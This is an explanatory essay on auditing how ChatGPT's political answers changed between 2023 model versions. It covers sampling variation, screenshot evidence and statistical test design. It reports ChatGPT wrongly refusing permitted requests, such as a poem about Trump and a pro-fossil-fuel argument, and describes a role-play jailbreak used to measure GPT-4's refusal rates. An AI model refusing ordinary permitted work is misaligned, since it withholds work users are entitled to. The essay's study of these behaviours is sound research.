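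Answers from chat websites vary too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* cites an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), who gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, repeating the prompt in a new chat changed the accuracy of the reply. The chatbots tested in the 2026 study itself were much more consistent. When they scored the same presidential action twice on the same day, the two scores had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for the Claude models and almost 4% for Google's Gemini. So a single answer can be fairly reliable for some chatbots and questions, but you need repeated runs to find out which ones.

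### Temperature zero does not remove the variation

The same prompt can get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Atil and colleagues ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times on each of five models, with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. When given a few worked examples first, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same option in all ten runs on 63% to 96% of the questions, depending on the task. Its exact wording varied more, and on one task all ten replies were identical for only 5.6% of the questions.

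The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

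On 10 September 2025, Horace He and colleagues proposed in *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that the order of the additions can differ between two identical requests because the number of other people using the server changes. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. But in the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, He and colleagues point out that a typical run of a model contains almost no step that depends on which core finishes first.

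A server handles many users' requests together in a batch because that is faster. The software chooses an order of additions to suit the size of the batch, which changes with traffic. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, although rerunning the same batch would give exactly the same scores. "Batch-invariant" software gives each request the same result whatever the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, He and colleagues ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies with standard software, but only one with their batch-invariant version. That version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

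This fits an earlier finding by Atil and colleagues, who got the same results every time they ran a Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. They could only speculate about what happened on OpenAI's servers.

Rounding affects screenshots much less than ordinary sampling does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test that ran one prompt through a model at temperature zero in five different batches. Only one batch changed the reply, and the change began at the 58th token, after the opening. Rounding could switch a refusal to an answer only if the model were almost equally likely to give either.

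Temperature zero has a more basic drawback for studying what users see. It shows the most likely token at each step but not how likely that token was. A model that is 51% likely to refuse looks the same as one that is 99% likely to refuse.

### What one run per version is worth

The cost of relying on one run is easy to work out for the Political Compass Test. Over 100 runs of each March 2023 snapshot, Weber and colleagues found that GPT-4 was on average 1.19 points closer to the economic centre than GPT-3.5. Single runs had standard deviations of 0.78 points for one model and 0.43 for the other. If they had run each model only once, the difference between the two scores would have had a standard deviation of

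$$\sqrt{0.78^2 + 0.43^2} = 0.89$$

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of comparisons of one run from each model would show a gap between −0.6 and 2.9 points. About one in eleven would wrongly put GPT-4 further left than GPT-3.5. With 100 runs of each model, the standard error is a tenth as large, 0.09 points, and 95% of comparisons would show a gap between 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Even if a researcher had run each model once and found a gap of exactly 1.19, they could not have told whether the models really differed. Two models with these spreads and no real difference between them would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

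The same arithmetic applies to retests of a single product, such as Rozado's in December 2022. If the website's answers varied by 0.78 points from sitting to sitting, two sittings of an unchanged version would differ by a point or more 36% of the time.

These scores cover a whole quiz, so random variation in the 62 answers partly cancels out. A screenshot shows only one reply, so nothing cancels out. If ChatGPT refuses a request 30% of the time, a single try will make it seem as if it either always refuses or never does.

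### The poem about Biden

On 31 January 2023, Jordan Liles of the fact-checking site Snopes reported that ChatGPT had declined to write a poem admiring Trump but had written one about Biden. CIMPLE Explorer, an index of fact-checks, lists Snopes' rating of the claim as "credible".

Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-ratings company AllSides, tested the claim the same day, after the company's staff saw it on Twitter. He opened a new account and immediately made both requests. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT replied that "as an AI language model" it tried to stay neutral and shouldn't glorify people associated with "divisive and controversial actions or statements". It then wrote the poem about Biden.

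Most people learned of the story from a tweet in early February by someone who had asked ChatGPT for a poem about Trump's "positive attributes". Semafor reported that the tweet had 29 million views and that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner and a co-founder of OpenAI, had replied, "It is a serious concern." *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a USA Today report, quotes ChatGPT's explanation that it didn't produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature", and then its description of Biden as "a leader with a heart so true".

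Press reports of the story differed in their details. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, ChatGPT offers instead to write an objective poem about Trump's legacy. Fortune (2023) described the request as a poem "praising" Trump and quoted a refusal about providing "neutral and informative answers". Because of these differences, the refusals seem to come from several conversations, whereas identical text might have been copied from one doctored image.

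Later attempts gave mixed results. On 3 February, Thapa (2023), in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, wrote that the problem was already fixed. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that in mid-April the prompt "Write a poem about" each president produced a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden. In a repeat test in early May, ChatGPT would write about Trump.

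| Date in 2023 | Reported by | Request | Trump | Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Snopes | Poem admiring him | Declined | Written |
| 31 January | AllSides | Poem admiring him | Declined | Written |
| Start of February | Semafor, on the viral tweet | Poem about his positive attributes | Declined | Written |
| 3 February | Thapa | Not specified | "Fixed" | – |
| Mid-April | Brookings | Poem about him | Declined | Written |
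| Early May | Brookings | Poem about him | Written | – |

The changes in the second-to-last column could be due to chance rather than decisions by OpenAI. The company's release notes list no update to the free model between 30 January and 13 February or between mid-April and early May, though OpenAI could have changed something without a note. If an unchanged model refused the Trump poem half the time, two tries would give different results half the time. Brookings doesn't report how many times it repeated the request on either date, so chance remains a good explanation for the difference between April and May.

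The prompt's wording also changed from one attempt to the next. A poem "about" Trump doesn't have to be flattering, so ChatGPT might refuse it less often than a poem "admiring" him.

### How many tries came before the screenshot?

Suppose ChatGPT treats Trump and Biden exactly alike and refuses each request 30% of the time. A user who sends both prompts once will get a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the user repeats the pair up to ten times, the probability of getting that contrast at least once is

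$$1 - 0.79^{10} = 0.91$$

ChatGPT is just as likely to do the reverse, writing a poem for Trump and refusing one for Biden. But a user who suspects a bias against Trump has little reason to post that result, and readers who see only the posted screenshot would conclude that ChatGPT favours Biden.

A screenshot of ChatGPT refusing one poem and writing the other can arise by chance, even if nobody cheats or tries more than once. ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Brookings. Suppose it refused each poem only 1% of the time, and a thousand people each tried the pair once. Each person would have about a 1% chance of seeing it refuse the first poem and write the second, but at least one of them would almost certainly see it, and one screenshot is enough for a viral tweet.

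This selection effect could explain the tweet, but it explains the checks that other people made after hearing the claim less well. They were testing a contrast that someone else had already specified, and Brechter seems to have reproduced it on the first try. If ChatGPT treated the two men alike, a single try would show the contrast at most 25% of the time, which would happen at a refusal rate of 50%. The chance that Snopes, AllSides and Brookings would all see it in one try each would then be at most 1 in 64.

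That calculation is a little too favourable to the claim, because each outlet may have tried more than once, and others may have failed to reproduce the contrast and published nothing. But Semafor reported that OpenAI staff thought ChatGPT should have answered the Trump request, and they had access to far more than a few screenshots. So ChatGPT probably refused poems about Trump more often than poems about Biden in early 2023.

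It is less clear whether ChatGPT treated Republicans worse than Democrats. The refusal AllSides received cited Trump's controversial record, not his party. A model's stated reason isn't reliable evidence of why it refused, but Thapa's experience is loosely consistent with this one, since ChatGPT readily praised Narendra Modi, India's right-wing prime minister. Swapping Trump for Biden in a prompt changes the person, his party and the amount of hostile text about him on the internet all at once.

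In another case from the same period, Alex Epstein, an author who campaigns for fossil fuels, posted a screenshot of his request for a ten-paragraph argument that using more of them would make people happier. Fox Business reported that Fox News Digital had confirmed ChatGPT's response, which rules out a fake. But there was no matching request for an equally one-sided argument against fossil fuels, which would be needed to show that ChatGPT favoured one side.

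### What a screenshot leaves out

For anyone studying updates, the most important detail a screenshot can omit is the model version, and a user could easily crop out the website's version label. OpenAI released a new version of the website's model on 30 January, the day before the Snopes and AllSides reports, so the Twitter posts that prompted those reports may show answers from the previous version.

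Even a complete screenshot may not identify the model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, but on six days it gave August 2026, although the name on the screen stayed the same. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the same political reforms as less contested. When Mistral moved the researcher's account to a new version of its chat service, the answers became markedly more cautious, and the main visible sign was a renamed menu option. Anyone comparing screenshots from before and after such a change could easily mistake a different system for the same one giving new answers.

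A screenshot may also leave out the earlier conversation. A user can tell a chatbot to play a fierce partisan, or to refuse any request about Trump, and then capture only the last exchange. Earlier questions can also influence an answer without the user intending it, so Brechter's use of a new account is valuable.

Finally, a screenshot may be fake, because anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a picture of it. If repeating the prompt produces the same reply, that is good evidence the screenshot is real, but failing to reproduce the reply proves little. If ChatGPT gives a certain reply 10% of the time, ten tries will miss it about 35% of the time. A genuine screenshot from December 2022 might have been impossible to confirm by February 2023, because OpenAI had replaced the model.

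### What matched and repeated prompts can show

An authentic screenshot proves that a reply was possible, which is sometimes enough. If OpenAI had claimed that ChatGPT never wrote partisan poems, the Biden poem would have refuted it. A single try can also show a little about frequency if the tester decided in advance to report whatever came back. A refusal on such a try would be surprising if the true refusal rate were below 5%. The viral tweet doesn't show even that much about frequency, because we don't know how many tries it took or how many other people had tried.

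Brookings' *The politics of AI* shows how much more a simple procedure can reveal than a single answer or screenshot. In mid-April 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT short political statements and their opposites, and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support", based on whether the facts supported each statement. They started a new chat for every statement and submitted each one three times, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

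| Statement | Reply | Reply to the opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on people with high incomes would benefit society | Support | Not support |
| Access to abortion should be a woman's right | Support | Not support |
| A universal basic income would be good policy | Not support | Not support |
| Stand-your-ground gun laws benefit society | Not support | Not support |
| The SAT is racially discriminatory (GPT-3.5) | Support | Not support |
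| The SAT is racially discriminatory (GPT-4) | Not support | Not support |

ChatGPT's two replies were consistent and leaned left on taxes, abortion, undocumented immigrants, single-payer healthcare and a ban on semi-automatic weapons. On a universal basic income, it rejected both statements, so a screenshot of the first reply would make it look conservative and one of the second would make it look progressive. Both screenshots would be authentic, and a user who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

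The Brookings article calls such pairs contradictory, which may be too strong. ChatGPT had to say whether facts supported each statement, and facts alone may not show that a basic income is good or bad policy. Replying "Not support" to both statements could be the most neutral answer the instructions allowed. But ChatGPT didn't apply that standard evenly, since it said the facts supported higher taxes on the rich.

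Three repetitions are better than one but still not many. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give the same answer three times in a row about half the time. The Brookings article presents its statements as examples and doesn't report how many others were tried, so its tables may still be somewhat selective. The consistent left-leaning pairs are convincing mainly because there are several of them, on different issues, and both models gave the same replies.

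Repetition exposed one unstable answer. GPT-3.5 answered "Support" every time to the statement that prosecutors should prosecute low-level offences such as shoplifting, but GPT-4 supported it only sometimes. Someone who asked GPT-4 once could have posted either reply as its position on crime. ChatGPT also struggled to be consistent on factual claims. When Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, tested it on 40 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, it matched PolitiFact's rating half the time.

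Matched prompts can also reveal a difference that a count of refusals would miss. When Brookings asked ChatGPT whether Biden was a good president and, in a separate prompt, whether Trump was, it began both replies by professing neutrality. It then listed some of Biden's "notable accomplishments" but none of Trump's. A reader would have to compare the two replies to notice the difference, and Brookings doesn't report whether it appeared every time.

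A small experiment of this kind would have been enough to address the dispute over the poems. Suppose someone had opened 20 new chats for each president, changing only the name in the prompt, and ChatGPT had refused 14 times for Trump and twice for Biden. The refusal rates would differ by 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Testing several other Republicans and Democrats would have helped show whether the difference was about party or only about Trump.

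## Why did the answers change?

Repeated, matched prompts can show that ChatGPT's answers changed, but not why. OpenAI may have changed the political answers on purpose, changed them by accident while training the model for something else, or replaced one model with another. A single update could involve all three. For most of the 2023 updates, the public evidence isn't enough to tell which causes were involved, though it does narrow down why GPT-4's response rate fell.

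### What OpenAI told its reviewers

On 1 February 2023, the day after Snopes and AllSides reported on the Trump poem, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted that the company was working to make ChatGPT's default settings "more neutral". He added that this was "harder than it sounds", according to Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*. CBS News reported that he also admitted that month to "shortcomings around bias".

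OpenAI published a fuller statement on 16 February, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* It said that many of the complaints about political bias and other objectionable output were valid. OpenAI told reviewers not to favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests and sometimes answered ones it should have refused.

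With the post, OpenAI published part of its guidelines for reviewers, a three-page document according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reprinted the main list. Under these guidelines, the chatbot should offer to describe the views of various people and movements on a controversial topic, and where possible break a loaded question into simpler factual ones. It shouldn't side with a political party or judge a group as good or bad. But it should generally write an argument for something if a user asks, unless the argument would promote the kind of idea or crime that has led to massive loss of life, such as slavery or genocide.

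Under the guidelines, the chatbot was supposed to write a one-sided essay on request but not take a side itself. GPT-4 came closer to this policy in June, when it replied that it had no personal opinions, than in March, when it chose a survey option. The June reply that Chen and colleagues quote still fell short, because it doesn't offer to describe anyone else's views.

The guidelines give "an argument for using more fossil fuels" as an example of a request that ChatGPT should fulfil "without qualifiers". The Verge notes that right-wing outlets had criticised ChatGPT for refusing this request. That refusal broke OpenAI's rules, at least as they stood in February.

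In *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, Boucher (2023) found it odd that the document was dated July 2022, months before the public complaints began. In *‘I can’t answer that’*, Kopytoff (2023) reports that OpenAI updated the document in December, using what it learned from the launch. The fossil-fuel example may have been part of that update, since it begins "a user asked", as if describing a real case.

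### How much can the policy explain?

OpenAI revised its guidelines for reviewers in December, around the time of the 15 December version of ChatGPT, whose answers Rozado thought had moved towards the centre. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact day of the revision. For it to have caused the shift, reviewers would have had to rate replies under the new guidelines and OpenAI would have had to retrain the model, all within about two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, which is possible but a tight schedule.

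A deliberate change is more plausible for later updates. In the February post, OpenAI promised reviewers clearer instructions on bias and on "controversial figures and themes", so a move towards the centre in June or November would match its stated aim. However, OpenAI didn't mention politics when it announced those models, and the February promise doesn't show what a particular update did.

OpenAI also promised to share information about its reviewers' demographics, let users customise ChatGPT and seek public input on its rules. It followed up the last promise on 25 May with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding such rules democratically. The grant programme is very unlikely to have affected the snapshots of 13 June, only 19 days later.

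In June, GPT-3.5 answered nearly every survey question while GPT-4 declined most of them. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the same written guidelines applied to both models, so the guidelines can't by themselves explain why the models diverged. OpenAI may have enforced them more strictly on GPT-4, or training may have affected the two models differently.

### Refusals learned by accident

Semafor's article suggests how ChatGPT could have learned to avoid Trump without anyone intending it. Human raters would have marked down incendiary replies on any subject. Much of the internet's writing about Trump is hostile or offensive, so his name may have triggered a caution that the model learned from ratings unrelated to him. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's account of how models generalise from ratings and would explain why ChatGPT refused to write a poem that OpenAI's staff thought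 it should have written.

Safety training could have had a similar effect on GPT-4's survey answers. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer" in June. Their best evidence comes from a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. When they asked GPT-4 to play an unfiltered, amoral chatbot, it answered 78% of their 100 sensitive requests in March and only 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 96%.

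A fall of 47 percentage points suggests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to keep refusing when users pushed it to answer. That training could easily have affected its responses to opinion questions too, because a survey prompt that says "Pick the best single option" also pushes the model to answer a question it might otherwise refuse, though for a harmless purpose.

### Did GPT-4 stop following instructions?

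Chen and colleagues propose the broader explanation that GPT-4 had become worse at following many kinds of instructions. They tested this with instructions that needed little knowledge or reasoning.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Tested on | Followed in March | Followed in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no within square brackets | 200 abstracts of research papers | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Don't say "sorry" or "as an AI model" | The sensitive requests | 74% | 19% |

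This could produce refusals in a survey. The model was trained to avoid taking sides, but the prompt contains an instruction to choose an option. If the March snapshot gave more weight to the prompt and the June snapshot gave more weight to its training, the March snapshot would choose an option and the June snapshot would decline, even if both had the same political views.

But the most dramatic figure in the table is weak evidence for this. The June snapshot put its answers in square brackets but wrote them with a capital letter, which Chen and colleagues counted as a failure. They might have found almost no change with a more lenient scoring rule. The capital letter would be a real problem for someone whose program expects a lower-case answer, but it has little to do with declining to give an opinion.

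The test of apologies is more relevant because many refusals begin with "as an AI model". GPT-4 used the banned phrases more often in June, and the rise in refusals can't fully explain this. If the extra instruction didn't affect which requests it refused, and its direct answers never contained the phrases, then it avoided them in 53 of its 79 refusals in March (67%) but in only 14 of 95 in June (15%). So even when it refused, it was much less likely in June to word the refusal as the user asked.

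Other results in the same paper are evidence against a general decline. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a program that looks up facts on Wikipedia and needs each reply in a set format. The share of final answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. They say the March figure was low partly because the March version didn't follow the format, even when it had found the right answer.

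On the medical exam, GPT-4 got 82.4% of the questions right in June, compared with 86.6% in March. The exam was multiple choice, like the survey, so the June snapshot must have chosen an answer at least 82.4% of the time. It still usually picked from a list when the question had a correct answer, so its refusals in the survey had more to do with opinions than with the format.

GPT-3.5 fits the instruction-following explanation slightly better. Chen and colleagues found no consistent change in how well it followed instructions, and its response rate didn't fall. But two models are too few to establish a link. GPT-3.5 also changed little in the jailbreak test, so the safety explanation fits it just as well.

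The argument is also partly circular, since Chen and colleagues count the survey refusals themselves as an example of worse instruction following. The more likely cause is training that made GPT-4 refuse or withhold opinions more consistently. It is not known whether OpenAI meant that training to apply to a question about America's future importance.

### Changed behaviour is not lost ability

When the first version of the paper appeared in July 2023, many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) argues that this confuses capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, but companies regularly fine-tune models, which changes their behaviour. We should therefore expect behaviour to vary a lot between updates while capabilities stay about the same.

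Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the prime-number test from "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" on 500 numbers that weren't prime. They found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and nearly always guessed "not prime" in June.

Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the paper, confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that it wasn't claiming OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse, as some users suspected it had done to save money. His co-author James Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

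Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a version of the paper that had four tests and no opinion survey. Their argument doesn't apply to the fall in response rate, which is a change in behaviour.

Fine-tuning seems the most likely cause of the changes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had been testing and adjusting it since then. The March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 therefore probably share the same pre-trained model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

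Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised a more serious problem for the survey result in a talk that October. They asked whether such tests measure something intrinsic to the model or "an artifact of your prompt". Chen and colleagues describe only one way of asking the model to choose an option, and another wording might have recovered many of the answers.

For some users, it makes little practical difference whether GPT-4 was unable to answer or refused to. A researcher who reran an old survey script on the June snapshot would have lost most of the answers either way.

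### A new model in place of the old one

ChatGPT's answers could change without a change to any model, simply because a user moved from one model to another. This happened when a subscriber switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in March, and again in November when OpenAI moved everyone using GPT-4 on the website to GPT-4 Turbo.

The rightward shift that Liu and colleagues measured between the June and November snapshots is harder to explain, though reports on their paper mention possible causes. Hedrih writes that a model's answers depend on its training material and its developers' instructions, and ZME Science adds reinforcement signals, the rewards used in fine-tuning. ZME Science also reports that the researchers called for more transparency and continuous monitoring.

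In November, OpenAI said that GPT-4 Turbo had knowledge up to April 2023, so its training text must have included newer material. OpenAI announced nothing similar for GPT-3.5, yet GPT-3.5 shifted further. If newer text were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. Fine-tuning is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for GPT-3.5, although the training text could have changed without including newer material.

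To test these causes properly, researchers would have to fine-tune the same pre-trained model twice with a single difference (such as the ratings on political replies) and give both versions the same quiz. They would also need to repeat each training run, because OpenAI says two runs on the same data can differ in political bias. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT because they don't have the training text, the ratings or the reward model. The snapshots they can compare may differ in all of these at once.

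OpenAI could have made this question easier to answer by describing what it had changed. In July 2023, during the dispute over Chen and colleagues' paper, Willison (2023) said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". OpenAI did publish release notes for the website, but they were too brief to help.

### What OpenAI measures now

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI criticises the Political Compass Test and similar quizzes for covering only a narrow part of everyday use, so its own prompts ask for open-ended answers.

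Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the post's "worst-case" results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Unjustified refusals were rare. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' neutrality more than strongly worded conservative prompts did.

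OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That figure covers replies on all topics, including recipes and homework. If one reply in 200 concerned politics, up to 2% of the political replies could be biased under this estimate. The grader is also one of the models being tested, so an independent check would be valuable.

The test reveals almost nothing about 2023, because OpenAI reports no scores for any model from that year and the overall score doesn't show whether a reply leans left or right. But it does show how hard it would be to call GPT-4's change that June an improvement or a deterioration. Under the 2025 rules, the March snapshot might lose marks for giving opinions as its own, and the June snapshot for declining without a good reason. The preferred reply would describe several views, much as in the 2022 guidelines.

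OpenAI has also replaced those three pages with a much longer public rulebook. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a 2025 revision meant to let ChatGPT discuss more controversial topics, a clear example of OpenAI deliberately changing its policy on refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of 27 October 2025, consists mainly of instructions for the model and doesn't record how OpenAI trained earlier models. The rules also don't necessarily describe what users get, since OpenAI acknowledged in the February 2025 edition that the models then in use did "not yet fully reflect" them.

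## How can a change in the model be told from chance?

A researcher has to show that ChatGPT's answers changed before asking why. Ruling out ordinary variation between replies requires testing both the old and new versions repeatedly. Researchers can no longer do this for ChatGPT's 2023 versions because OpenAI has withdrawn the models.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A one-off audit tests a model on one date, but readers usually see the result months later. Rozado published his January results in March, which is quick for a journal, but by then OpenAI had changed the website's model twice. Motoki and colleagues' first paper took five months from submission to publication. Six weeks before it came out, OpenAI announced that it would shut down text-davinci-003, the model they tested.

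Nobody can go back to an earlier version of the website, so each website test from 2023, including Rozado's three rounds and Hartmann and colleagues' experiments, could be repeated only until the next update. Snapshots last longer, until OpenAI shuts them down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives these shutdown dates for the models that the main studies used.

| Model | Shutdown date | Used by |
|---|---|---|
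| text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 | Motoki and colleagues (2023) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 | Chen and colleagues; Fujimoto and Takemoto; Weber and colleagues |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 | Chen and colleagues; Röttger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Chen and colleagues; Weber and colleagues |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 | Röttger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
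| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 | Röttger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | Chen and colleagues; Röttger and colleagues; Faulborn and colleagues |

The page also lists gpt-4-1106-preview under 23 October 2026, but according to a reply in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that snapshot had already been shut down in March. By November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any 2023 snapshot, so gpt-4-0613 has presumably been shut down too.

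A comparison of two snapshots can't be rerun once either is shut down. Chen and colleagues' survey became impossible to rerun in September 2024 for GPT-3.5 and in March 2026 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' paper appeared in early 2025, after OpenAI had shut down the older GPT-3.5 snapshot, so readers could never repeat its GPT-3.5 comparison through OpenAI's ordinary API.

OpenAI first planned to retire the March 2023 snapshots on 13 September 2023 but extended the date after customers objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*. Under the first plan, readers of Chen and colleagues' July paper would have had about two months to check it.

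OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date. Microsoft also hosts copies of OpenAI's models on its own schedule, but these don't always last longer. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* page listed 6 June 2025 as the end date for its copy of gpt-4-0314, more than nine months before OpenAI's. Most people can study the 2023 models only through the replies that researchers saved. Nobody can collect a third run for Chen and colleagues' study, but they published their replies, so anyone can still score those in a new way.

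### A design for repeated tests

Most of the disputes over the 2023 results come from something the researchers didn't fix, repeat or record. A sound design would go roughly like this:

1. Write the prompts and the scoring rules before the first run, and use them unchanged for every version. Fujimoto and Takemoto's comparison with Rozado failed at this point.
2. Send each question many times to each version, and start a new chat each time.
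3. Test at least one version twice, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, and use the difference between the two runs as the baseline.
4. Report how often each version refuses, and separately which way its answers lean.
5. Ask each question both with a list of options and without one.
6. Record the date, the exact model name, the temperature and any background instructions. "ChatGPT" or "gpt-4" isn't enough.
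7. Keep every reply in full, including the refusals, so that others can apply their own definitions after the model has gone.

The rerun used for the baseline in step 3 should vary everything that the comparison varies, except the model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, chatbots scored presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day. The two runs on one day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, and runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. One more day of news could hardly change a judgment about something a president did years ago. The more likely cause is that the items were shuffled each day but kept in the same order for both runs on that day. Someone who used the same-day difference as the baseline could have mistaken the effect of shuffling for drift.

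### How many replies are enough?

Suppose an old version refuses 30 of 100 requests for a political poem and a new version refuses 45 of 100. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} = 0.068$$

The gap of 15 percentage points is therefore 2.2 standard errors. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

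With only 20 replies from each version, the same rates would mean 6 refusals and 9. The standard error rises to 15 points, so the gap is only 1.0 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about a third of the time. This doesn't show that the model stayed the same, because a test of that size would usually miss a real change. If the true refusal rates are 30% and 45%, these are the rough chances of finding a gap beyond 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold:

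| Replies from each version | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.1 points | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 6.8 points | 2.2 | 59% |
| 160 | 5.3 points | 2.8 | 79% |

So even 100 replies would miss this fairly large change about two times in five.

The threshold allows a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. Comparing two versions separately on each of the Political Compass Test's 62 statements should therefore produce about three apparent changes even if the model hasn't changed. A researcher can avoid this by choosing one main measure in advance or by using a stricter threshold for single questions.

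### More replies or more questions?

A thousand replies to the Trump poem request would give a precise estimate of how often ChatGPT refuses to write it, but almost no information about how often it declines a question on abortion, because an update can raise refusals on one subject and lower them on another.

Suppose the change in refusal rate varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher wants to know the average change across political questions in general, so she picks $K$ of them at random and collects $R$ replies to each from both versions. With refusal rates of about 30% and 45%, the standard error of her estimate is roughly

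$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{K} + \frac{0.46}{KR}}$$

The term with 0.20 comes from her choice of questions, and the one with 0.46 comes from chance in the replies. If she collects 1,000 replies per version to a single question, the standard error is 20 points. Nearly all of that comes from the choice of question, so sending the same question another thousand times would hardly help. If she spreads the 1,000 replies over 50 questions instead, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

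This limits the conclusions that some of the bigger 2023 studies can support. Weber and colleagues' 100 runs per model give a precise score for the Political Compass Test's 62 statements. The runs are much weaker evidence about how ChatGPT answers other political questions, because the test's statements weren't chosen at random.

### What a snapshot test can show about the website

Testing two snapshots isolates the effect of changing the model, but it can't show exactly what visitors to the website saw, because OpenAI controls the background instructions and settings there and sometimes chooses the model.

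Recent entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show how much can change this way. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, in an update whose title refers to the system prompt. In March it began moving paying users who reach their usage limit to a smaller model. On 4 February OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had reduced the time some models spend reasoning, at one setting by accident. The notes have no January entry about this, so for more than three weeks anyone testing the website would have had no public record of the change. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left it in the API, so a researcher could still test a model that ordinary users could no longer reach.

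Testing the website directly has its own problems. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* that they used APIs, although their real interest was voters, because they had more than 12,000 questions and most chatbot sites limited how many messages a user could send. The sites also adapted replies to a user's past chats, which was hard to switch off, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day.

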